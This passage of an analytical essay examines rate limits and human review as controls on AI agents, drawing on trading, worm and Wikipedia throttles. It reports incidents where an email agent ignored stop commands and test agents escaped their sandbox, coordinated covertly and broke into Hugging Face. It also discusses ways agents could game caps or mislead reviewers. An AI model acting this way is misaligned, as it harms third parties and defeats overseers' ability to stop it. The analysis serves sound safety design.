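The score can also miss delayed effects. In Turner's tests, a simpler version that compared outcomes only one step ahead disabled the off-switch because the shutdown was still two steps away. Similarly, a script that an agent schedules for midnight changes little when the agent creates it. Leaking a secret may not affect the agent's abilities, so attainable utility preservation may miss the leak unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on keeping the secret.

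Both methods were designed to shape the agent's objective, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. An operator who wants a hard cap needs separate software to estimate each action's impact and block anything over the limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the approach to language-model agents by replacing the calculated abilities with scores from other evaluators, but the result can be no more informative than those scores.

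### What plain counts do well

A plain count is easy to apply because it needs no estimate of harm, and anyone with the log can check it. If an agent has sent 101 emails under a limit of 100, its owner and the operator have little to argue about, but they could argue for much longer over whether one of those emails had an impact of 0.3 or 0.6.

Caps on the number of actions also work against harms that need volume. Suppose a fraudulent message defrauds one in every 10,000 recipients. An agent that sends a million messages a day defrauds 100 people a day, while an agent limited to 100 messages a day defrauds one person about every 100 days.

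Mass scanning, in which a program tries internet addresses one after another to find vulnerable computers, takes even more actions. IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A program could try them all in 72 minutes at a million a second, but would need 136 years at one a second.

An agent making ten guesses a second can try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes in about 17 minutes. If it is capped at five guesses an hour, it can try only 120 in a day, which gives it a 1.2 per cent chance of finding the code if the code is random.

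People don't choose codes at random, however, so an agent that starts with the most popular ones will do better than 1.2 per cent. A capped fraudster can also choose the most promising victims, so caps work best when the agent can't tell in advance which attempts will succeed. And if the limiter counts guesses separately for each account, an agent can try one popular code on each of a million accounts without reaching any limit.

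An operator can use a plain count for ordinary actions and a separate rule for those with high leverage. Let $h$ be the greatest harm from an ordinary action, $H$ the greatest harm from a high-leverage one, and $M(T)$ the number of high-leverage actions the agent may take in time $T$ without approval. Then

$$\text{harm before the stop} \;\le\; N(T) \times h + M(T) \times H.$$

In the opening example, requiring approval for the million-dollar transfer makes $M(T)$ zero and brings the hourly bound back to $1,000, if the reviewer catches the mistake.

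The operator must also put every action in the right group. At PocketOS, that would have meant classifying the deletion of a storage volume as high-leverage even when the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment.

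## What throttles did to trading programs, computer worms and Wikipedia bots

People deliberately slowed automated systems in stock markets, computer networks and Wikipedia long before language-model agents existed. Researchers have measured the results in the first two. The systems were simpler than today's agents, but they could also go wrong faster than people could react.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

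On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. The broker accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reconstructed that morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the switch that had once turned that old code on. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares already traded, so the old code kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

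Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second and 19,000 for each customer order. The average trade involved about 100 shares and lost about $115. Almost any one of these trades would have been harmless alone, unlike the single call that did all the damage at PocketOS.

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit that could have stopped this, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Instead, Knight relied on staff watching a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. If those positions had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million in under a second.

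Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made things worse because those servers then began to run the old code too. The harm inequality assumes that the cap stays in place until people have stopped the system. Knight had no effective cap, so a mistaken repair could increase the rate of harm during the response time.

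A plain limit on orders per second would have been hard to set, because the router normally carried at least one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If Knight had allowed at most 100 trades for each customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 trades. At a loss of $115 per trade, Knight would have lost about $2.4 million. This estimate is rough because Knight's own trading moved prices, which affected the loss on each trade. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

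US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls to prevent duplicate orders and breaches of their capital limits. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but it hadn't considered in that review what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

### Europe's trading throttles

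Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before they reach the market. Firms must block orders priced outside set limits and orders of unusually large value or size. They must also limit the number of messages they send to submit, change or cancel orders. The limits on value and size reduce $h$, the harm one action can do, while the message limit reduces $N(T)$.

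Article 15 also requires a throttle on repeated executions. The firm counts how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number the system "shall be automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU, and the quotation is from the UK text as of June 2026.

This throttle is a quota that staff can renew. If it allows $n$ executions before it stops the system, and staff restart the system $k$ times before they find the fault, then

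$$\text{harm} \;\le\; (k+1) \times n \times h.$$

Suppose a firm's throttle stops a strategy after 500 executions, each of which can lose at most $200. A faulty strategy can then lose at most $100,000, whether staff respond in a minute or the next morning. But each time they restart it without fixing the fault, they risk another $100,000. Requiring a person to restart the strategy gives little protection unless that person can work out what went wrong, and Knight's staff misdiagnosed their problem.

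Firms can submit a blocked order anyway, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. This lets firms make an urgent trade without switching off the whole control.

The European Commission also requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, so that old orders don't execute after the program has stopped. Firms must test their controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Such a test could have exposed the delays in Knight's monitoring tool.

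The firm chooses most of these numbers itself. It knows its normal trading best, but it also has a commercial reason to choose loose limits. A separate rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), therefore requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second.

### A fee on excess messages in Oslo

In September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging traders who sent far more orders than they completed. High-frequency trading programs may place and cancel an order within a fraction of a second. The exchange argued that this traffic forced everyone to pay for faster equipment and made it harder to see real supply and demand.

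*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) describes a fee for traders who sent more than 70 counted messages per completed order in a month. Each message over that allowance cost 0.05 Norwegian kroner. A trader with 10,000 completed orders and a million counted messages would be 300,000 messages over and owe 15,000 kroner. The fee was a soft cap, since traders could keep sending messages if they were willing to pay.

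The exchange excluded from its message count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second and changes that improved the price or quantity on offer, because these help other people trade. It counted orders that traders cancelled within a second. To stop traders from raising their allowance with tiny purchases, it ignored completed orders worth less than 500 kroner.

Jørgensen and colleagues compared May 2012, when the exchange announced the fee, with September, using each trader's ratio of all messages to trades in each stock. In the 64 cases where the ratio had been above 50 in May, it fell by 36 per cent on average. In the 2,311 cases below 50, it rose by 54 per cent on average, although the median didn't change.

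They take this as evidence that traders responded to the fee. That is plausible, but unusually high or low ratios in one month would tend to move back toward the average in the next even without a fee. Their other test provides even weaker evidence. Where the ratio was above 50 in the first half of September, it fell by only three per cent on average in the second half, and the median change was zero.

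The evidence that the fee did little harm is stronger. Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks likely to exceed the limit with stocks unlikely to exceed it, and found no significant change in trading costs, price swings or the number of shares on offer at the best price. They also compared Oslo with rival exchanges that traded the same stocks and found no sign that its market had deteriorated. The exchange told them that no trader had yet paid the fee.

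In Italy, by contrast, the spread between the best buying and selling prices widened by 15 per cent when the country introduced its fee, according to a study by Friederich and Payne that Jørgensen and colleagues cite. The Italian threshold was looser, at 100 messages per trade, but the exchange calculated it daily and had no exemption for orders that helped other traders. In Canada, where the regulator began charging partly by message, Malinova, Park and Riordan found that spreads widened by nine per cent as high-speed traders who quoted prices to others pulled back.

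Oslo's exemptions are a likely reason for the difference, although the countries and their markets also differed in other ways. A trader who constantly updates a useful price can send as many messages as one who floods the exchange with short-lived orders. A fee that treats them alike discourages both from sending messages, and ordinary investors then pay more to trade.

Traders may also have placed larger orders. Jørgensen and colleagues' 2016 draft reported that traders increased their average order size, but the published version mentions larger orders only as a possible response, so the finding is uncertain. If it is right, traders put more into each counted action, as any capped agent has reason to do.

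### The virus throttle

A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine with little or no human help. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines in 30 minutes, too fast for people to analyse it and distribute a defence. The year before, Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had proposed slowing such programs automatically.

Williamson writes in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. His throttle therefore limits only connections to new machines.

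*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that keeps a list of five recently contacted addresses and lets connections to them through at once. It queues any other connection and releases one new address a second, which replaces the oldest on the list. If a healthy program makes a few unusual connections, there is only a slight delay. When the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

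If a worm tries $s$ new addresses a second, the queue grows by about $s - 1$ a second, so it should fill in about $100/(s-1)$ seconds. The table compares this estimate with the average times that Twycross and Williamson measured.

| Program | Attempts a second | Estimated time to block | Measured time | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.26 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.56 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
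| Test worm | 100 | 1.01 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.50 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The estimate works well up to 100 attempts a second. The throttle stopped faster worms much sooner than the formula predicts, presumably because they sent their attempts in bursts. The rate for Nimda, a real worm from 2001, is uncertain, since Twycross and Williamson give 120 in one place and about 200 in another.

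The throttle caused few problems for uninfected machines. Researchers who installed it reported no loss of performance. In a simulation using recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, most connections went through without delay, and the throttle never flagged legitimate traffic as a worm. Twycross and Williamson call these results preliminary, and other workplaces might have programs that legitimately contact many new machines.

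The throttle never blocks a worm that tries no more than one new address a second, because the queue never grows. Such a worm can contact up to 86,400 new machines a day, compared with more than 10 million for an unthrottled worm making 120 attempts a second. The throttle catches fast worms within seconds and slows the rest enough to give people more time to respond.

Worms that attempt connections only slightly faster than the limit do the most damage before the alarm. At two attempts a second, the queue fills in about 100 seconds, and the throttle lets about 100 connections through in that time. At 1.1 attempts a second, the queue takes nearly 17 minutes to fill, and about 1,000 connections get through.

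The worms in these tests couldn't adapt to the throttle, but someone who knew the rule could write a worm that attacked the five recent addresses first, since the throttle doesn't limit connections to those. A worm that controlled the whole machine might also switch the throttle off. The tests didn't cover that case, because the infected copy of Windows ran as a virtual machine inside Linux, and the throttle was in Linux.

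### Throttling only some of the machines

The virus throttle protects other machines from infection, not the one it runs on, so its effect depends on how many owners install it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated the test ten times for each level of installation.

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
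| None | all 16 in just over 20 minutes | full |
| 25% | all 16 in slightly less time | down by about a quarter |
| 50% | all 16 in slightly less time | down by more than half |
| 75% | about half in the same time, and not all 16 after 70 minutes | down to about a tenth |
| All | none | soon zero |

Throttling half the machines reduced the traffic but didn't slow the infection. Infection times were slightly shorter, but this may be chance, since a worm that picks its targets at random spreads unevenly on such a small network.

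Throttles might work better in a larger network. Suppose a share $p$ of machines have a throttle that stops them from infecting others. Only a share $1-p$ of newly infected machines then pass the worm on, so early in an outbreak the number of active spreaders takes $1/(1-p)$ times as long to double. Throttling half the machines would double that time, and throttling three-quarters would quadruple it. But a few unthrottled machines can still infect all the others eventually.

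The owner who installs the throttle gets little of the benefit, so each owner has a reason to leave it to others. A cap on an agent that could harm strangers has the same problem. The cap slows the operator's work, and the strangers remain exposed to every uncapped agent.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's volunteers use bots, programs that edit articles automatically, for repetitive work such as correcting common misspellings. A faulty bot can damage thousands of articles, but Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of each page, so editors can usually undo the bot's changes. They can let a bot edit first and check its work afterwards, as long as it doesn't edit much faster than they can check.

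English Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots on trial, and approved bots on all but the most urgent tasks, to edit slowly enough for people to review their edits when necessary. It also asks operators to avoid unnecessary requests to the servers. Bots without a "bot flag", a label that marks an account as automated, should edit more slowly because their edits are more visible to other editors.

Another language edition has used fixed limits. Its policy limits bots without a flag to less than one edit a minute and flagged bots to 12 a minute, or three a minute during the busiest hours. Fixed limits are easier to check, but they don't account for how long each edit takes to review. A reviewer may need one second to approve a corrected spelling and several minutes to check a rewritten sentence.

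According to Wikipedia's dictionary of bot terms, editors discuss each new task and normally let the bot try it before they approve it. A short trial usually finds common faults but misses rare ones. A trial of 50 edits has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one mistake if the bot gets one edit in 20 wrong, but only about a five per cent chance if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. At 12 edits a minute around the clock, a bot with the lower error rate would make about 17 mistakes a day, so editors still need the speed limit after the trial.

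Bots can also adjust their speed to the load on Wikipedia's servers. The main database sends its changes to several copies, which fall behind when the servers are busy. A bot can include a setting called maxlag, a number of seconds, in each request. If the copies are further behind than that, the server refuses the request and the bot tries again later.

The maxlag limit protects the servers but doesn't help reviewers much, because servers may be least busy at night, when few editors are awake to check the bots' work. In August 2008, operators on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page (*Bot policy/Archive 23*) debated whether bots that respected maxlag still needed fixed gaps between requests. One participant was reluctant to let editing bots speed up whenever the servers had spare capacity. An operator who wants to protect both servers and reviewers can respect maxlag and also keep a fixed gap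 between requests.

The case for Wikipedia's limits rests on experience, not on experiments like those in Oslo or at Hewlett-Packard. Wikipedia also has many volunteers who can see and reverse a bot's changes, an advantage most users of AI agents lack, though how many actions a reviewer can check properly is a separate problem.

### When reaching the cap is the alarm

The virus throttle worked because it limited connections to new machines, which worms make constantly and healthy machines make rarely. A cap on all connections would have had to be loose enough for ordinary browsing, so a worm could have contacted many more new machines. Knight could similarly have counted all its orders, which were numerous on any normal day, or the trades per customer order, which rose to about 19,000 only because of the fault.

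When a cap is well above normal behaviour and well below harmful behaviour, reaching it is strong evidence that something is wrong. Software can then stop the system without waiting for a person to notice. The cap therefore shortens the response time $T$ in the harm inequality, as well as limiting the number of actions within that time. With the Nimda worm, $T$ fell to a quarter of a second.

A cap that serves as an alarm should be high enough that raising it would not help a healthy agent in its ordinary work. If healthy agents often reach the cap, reaching it is weak evidence that something is wrong. A request limit on a model API makes a poor alarm because busy agents reach it routinely.

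An operator might use this approach for an email assistant that writes to dozens of colleagues a day but rarely to anyone new. A cap of 200 emails a day would hardly affect a malfunction that sent private files to 150 strangers. A cap of five new recipients a day would stop it after five, and the sixth attempt could alert the owner. The first five strangers would still receive the files, so high-leverage actions still need separate controls.

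Even rare false alarms can burden staff who oversee many agents. If 10,000 agents each set off one false alarm a year by reaching their cap, staff will receive about 27 a day. Williamson's queue reduces false alarms by delaying the first unusual connections and stopping the machine only if they pile up. A cap without such a queue would raise an alarm at the first excess action.

An alarm also has to lead to action. No one at Knight acted on the emails, whereas the European throttle keeps the trading system off until someone restarts it.

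A system that can observe its own count may stay just below the limit. Traders on the Oslo exchange could follow their message-to-trade ratios during the month, and none had paid the fee when Jørgensen and colleagues wrote. That suited an exchange that wanted less traffic, but if it had been using the threshold to detect manipulators, it would have missed any who kept to 69 messages per trade.

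## Whether a slower agent leaves people time to intervene

The response time $T$ in the harm inequality has four parts. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent is doing, decide to stop it, and then stop it:

$$T = T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}.$$

A cap limits what the agent can do during each part. It may also shorten the second part, because people have fewer actions to read. It doesn't shorten the other three, and it can lengthen the first.

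Suppose an agent sends customers wrong invoices, and its owner starts to investigate after the tenth complaint. If one customer in five complains straight away, the tenth complaint comes after about 50 invoices, whether the agent sends ten a minute or one. The owner then needs 20 minutes to find the cause, decide what to do and switch the agent off. In that time the faster agent sends 200 more invoices, for a total of 250, and the slower one sends 20 more, for a total of 70. Cutting the rate by 90 per cent therefore cuts the number of wrong invoices by only 72 per cent. If the owner had checked the invoices every hour instead of waiting for complaints, the cap would have cut the number by the full 90 per cent.

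In general, if people notice a fault after $m$ harmful actions and the agent takes $r$ a minute, the total is about

$$m + r\,(T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}).$$

A lower $r$ reduces only the second term.

### Stopping an email agent

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an AI agent had been rapidly deleting email from her inbox. She wrote that she had told it to confirm before acting (IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post). The agent ran on OpenClaw, AI agent software that people can run on their own computers. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

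Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when the software condenses the earlier part of a long task to make room for more. She had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well. If the size of the real inbox triggered the compaction, as she believes, the fault couldn't have shown up in the small test.

Reports of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account.

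Once Yue was watching, she seems to have understood the problem and decided to act almost immediately, but stopping the agent took longer. A cap would have helped a great deal during that delay. If she took three minutes to reach the computer and the agent deleted two messages a second, it would have deleted 360. A cap of five a minute would have held it to 15, provided the limiter counted messages rather than commands. A stop command that worked from the phone would have helped even more, without slowing the agent's ordinary work.

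### The reviewer's queue

An operator can avoid a race like this by requiring approval before each action. The agent can then act only as fast as a person can review its requests. Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour on average, requests arrive at random and independently, and some take much longer to review than others.

Let $\lambda$ be the number of requests arriving in an hour, $\mu$ the number the reviewer can handle, and $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. In the standard model of such a queue, the chance that exactly $n$ requests are waiting or under review is $(1-\rho)\rho^n$. The average number is therefore $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which equals $\lambda/(\mu-\lambda)$. Dividing by the arrival rate gives the mean time to clear a request, including the review itself:

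$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

| Requests an hour | Reviewer busy | Average number waiting or under review | Mean time to clear one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 9 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 1 hour |
| 25 | 100% | grows by 5 an hour | no steady value |

If a reviewer can handle at most 20 requests an hour, going from 15 requests an hour to 19 adds about a quarter to the work but makes the delay five times as long, because the reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Above 20 an hour the backlog keeps growing, and at 25 it reaches about 40 requests by the end of an eight-hour day. A cap set for oversight therefore has to be well below the reviewer's top speed.

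The same figures apply if the agent acts first and the reviewer checks the log afterwards, but then the delay is part of the response time. At a steady 15 actions an hour, the reviewer has yet to finish checking an average of three actions that have already taken effect, and at 19 an hour that average rises to 19.

Twenty agents that each send 15 requests an hour send 300 in total. Fifteen reviewers could handle 300 an hour only if they were never idle. With random arrivals their backlog would grow, so the company needs more reviewers. Sixteen, or four for every five agents, would clear a request in about five minutes on average if they shared one queue and each could judge any agent's work. If the company has only one reviewer and wants to keep the total at 15 requests an hour, each agent can send one every 80 minutes.

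Twenty an hour may also be too many. *Rate Limiting and Throttle*, a guide to designing agents, says that a person can carefully review only five to ten items an hour, though it offers no measurements. It warns that reviewers who receive 50 items in five minutes will approve them all without proper checks. The queue model doesn't account for this because it assumes that people work at the same speed however many requests are waiting. Real reviewers can clear a backlog by reading less, so a short queue doesn't prove that the cap suits the reviewer.

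### How people handle approval requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent. A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops. Turns typically last about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes.

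Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. That may be right, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people catch harmful actions in time, because users were mostly directing the work. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

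The same study examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that outside developers had built on Claude. Claude judged 0.8 per cent of them to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 100 actions an hour would take an irreversible one about every 75 minutes. A person could easily review that many if something reliably picked them out. But the average covers very different agents, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a test.

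According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the company used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. People may take more care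 with their own projects than in a paid study. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways.

If the drop from 17 to 5 per cent does reflect fatigue, a cap could help by reducing the number of prompts. But it would only bring reviewers back to 17 per cent, and even fresh reviewers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. If an agent keeps proposing harmful commands and the reviewer has an independent 17 per cent chance of spotting each one, about five get through on average before the first refusal. At 5 per cent, 19 do. As with random accidents, a lower rate alone doesn't change these numbers. Real reviewers may do worse, since someone who misreads one command will probably misread the next one like it.

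Independent researchers have found similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it may authorise any code in the script. The sample can't show how often review works because it contains only failures.

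*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested letting people write an agent's permission rules in advance. These participants saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their task than people using the other designs, yet they approved more of them. The agent carried out 148 such actions under this design. Participants had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically. Fewer requests therefore didn't make people stricter, but the design may have affected their decisions in other ways, because they saw only requests covered by their own "ask me" rules. Those made up 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they had left most decisions for later.

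Even attentive reviewers disagree about what is dangerous. When several people labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The paper also argues that sending more actions to people for review can make a system less safe, because each request uses up some of their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, since they may just be tired. It found that practitioners supervise an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, their trust in the agent and how rushed they are.

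### Approval that requires understanding

In a talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a stricter form of approval that an AI system would enforce on itself. Before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone, the system would have to make sure that a person understood the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. It might teach the person the background and even give them a quiz.

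This method deals directly with the second part of the response time, which a cap affects only indirectly, but it takes much more of the reviewer's time. If each explanation and quiz takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can handle four requests an hour, and at three an hour the queue formula gives a mean time of one hour. Twenty agents that each make one such request an hour would need more than five reviewers. It is therefore practical only for a small share of actions, and someone has to decide which ones.

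Schulman called the idea preliminary and deeply flawed. He expects strong pressure to drop it because it slows things down. He is more worried that regulators would use it to keep AI out of jobs it should be able to do. He compared this to New York's subway trains still having conductors because their union lobbied for them.

A quiz also tests only whether the person has understood what the system explained. If the agent has misread its instructions, its explanation may pass on the mistake, and a deceptive agent could leave out the important fact. Questions based on a separate record of the agent's actions would be harder to get around. No one seems to have tested whether people who pass such a quiz catch more harmful actions than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's experiment.

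### Nine days at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but found a way out and went looking for solutions to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, that its own agents were responsible.

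The agents did not act especially fast. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between the early morning of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to its timeline in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 2.7 a minute, about a hundredth of AlphaStar's limit. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July. That is an average of 5.3 a minute. These are only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and the averages may hide bursts. But a limit of ten a minute on the whole group would have been well above the busiest day's recorded average.

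The table shows how many actions different caps allow over a response time of ten minutes and over nine days.

| Cap | In 10 minutes | In 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a minute | 10 | 12,960 |
| 5 a minute | 50 | 64,800 |
| 60 a minute | 600 | 777,600 |

To keep an agent to 100 actions in nine days, the cap would have to be one every two hours and ten minutes.

A slower agent would have given OpenAI's staff more time to intervene, but they already had weeks, and their main difficulty was recognising what they were seeing and deciding what to do. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI's technical report says that staff traced the activity to the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had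 taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and fixed some of the weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the incident weren't aware of how significant the agents' messages to one another were.

High volume even helped people notice, because the alert on 5 July followed an outage caused by the agents' heavy use of the service. A cap that kept the service running might have delayed the discovery, unless reaching the cap also raised an alarm, as it did with the virus throttle.

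Stopping the agents also took days. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI halted the active tests, and on 20 July it blocked all tests of that type. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible was shut down. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic.

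Hugging Face had a different difficulty, because its staff had to find the successful attack among thousands of failed attempts, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. One person reviewing 20 actions an hour would need 880 hours, or 22 working weeks, to review 17,600 actions. Hugging Face instead used AI agents to analyse the log, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says took hours rather than the usual days. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

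A cap on the agents' action rate would have reduced this evidence, but perhaps not the damage. If the agents could tell which attempts were likely to fail, they might have skipped those and broken in with far fewer actions, leaving less for Hugging Face's monitoring to find.

The number of agents matters too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. Capping each at one action a minute would still have allowed a combined rate about 440 times the average that Hugging Face recorded, so only a limit on the total could have restrained them.

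### How slow is slow enough

The right cap depends on how quickly people can stop the agent. If an operator can tolerate 50 harmful actions and people can stop the agent within ten minutes, the agent can be allowed five actions a minute, which is enough for much useful work. If they need nine days, it can be allowed only one action about every four hours and 20 minutes. Cutting the response time from nine days to one hour would allow a cap 216 times as high for the same maximum harm. When detection is slow, better monitoring therefore usually helps more than a tighter cap.

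A cap helps people intervene most in cases like Yue's, where a person recognises the fault at once, each action does a little harm, and the person only needs time to reach the off-switch. It can also keep an approval queue short enough for careful review. It helps little when a single permitted action does most of the damage or when the harmful actions look like ordinary work. In those cases people may have plenty of time and still let the agent continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

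A cap that once worked can fail when the operator adds more agents, because the same reviewers have to oversee all of them. The operator then has to hire more reviewers, leave most of the agents idle, or stop sending most actions to people for review.

Many companies are choosing to have software review actions at the agent's speed. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and that the agent often then finds a safer way without asking the user. Even if every block went to a person, someone who could review 15 blocks an hour could keep up with about 375 checked actions an hour. But that person would see only what the classifier had blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people approved all but six of those. A cap on the total number of actions would still limit how many such commands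 could run before anyone found out.

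## Fixed limits and limits that change with risk

The time people need to stop an agent can change from hour to hour. Suppose a company can tolerate 50 harmful actions. If staff can stop the agent within ten minutes during the day, the cap can be five actions a minute. If nobody checks on it for eight hours overnight, the cap has to be about six an hour. A fixed limit set at the daytime cap would allow 2,400 harmful actions overnight, while one set at the overnight cap would hold the agent to about a fiftieth of the rate the company could allow during the day.

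A fixed limit stays the same until a person changes it, while a risk-adaptive limit tightens or loosens automatically as the estimated risk changes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) traces the risk-adaptive approach to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON proposed giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on access to secret documents, with riskier access requiring more tokens.

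### Signal, rule and override

An adaptive limit needs a signal of the current risk, a rule that sets the cap based on that signal, and a person or program allowed to override the result. In the example above, the signal is the time of day and the rule sets one of two caps. The company might let a manager keep the daytime cap for an urgent job, provided someone stays to watch.

A clock is easy to check and hard for an agent to influence. Most other signals are less reliable.

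| Signal | Example of its use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Fewer deletions than edits | An edit can also erase everything in a file |
| Reversibility | More changes where a backup exists | The backup may be out of date |
| The agent's record | A higher limit after a month without mistakes | People may have missed the mistakes |
| Unusual behaviour | A lower limit when emails go to many new addresses | A new but legitimate task also looks unusual |
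| System load | Fewer requests when servers are busy | A harmful request may put no strain on a server |

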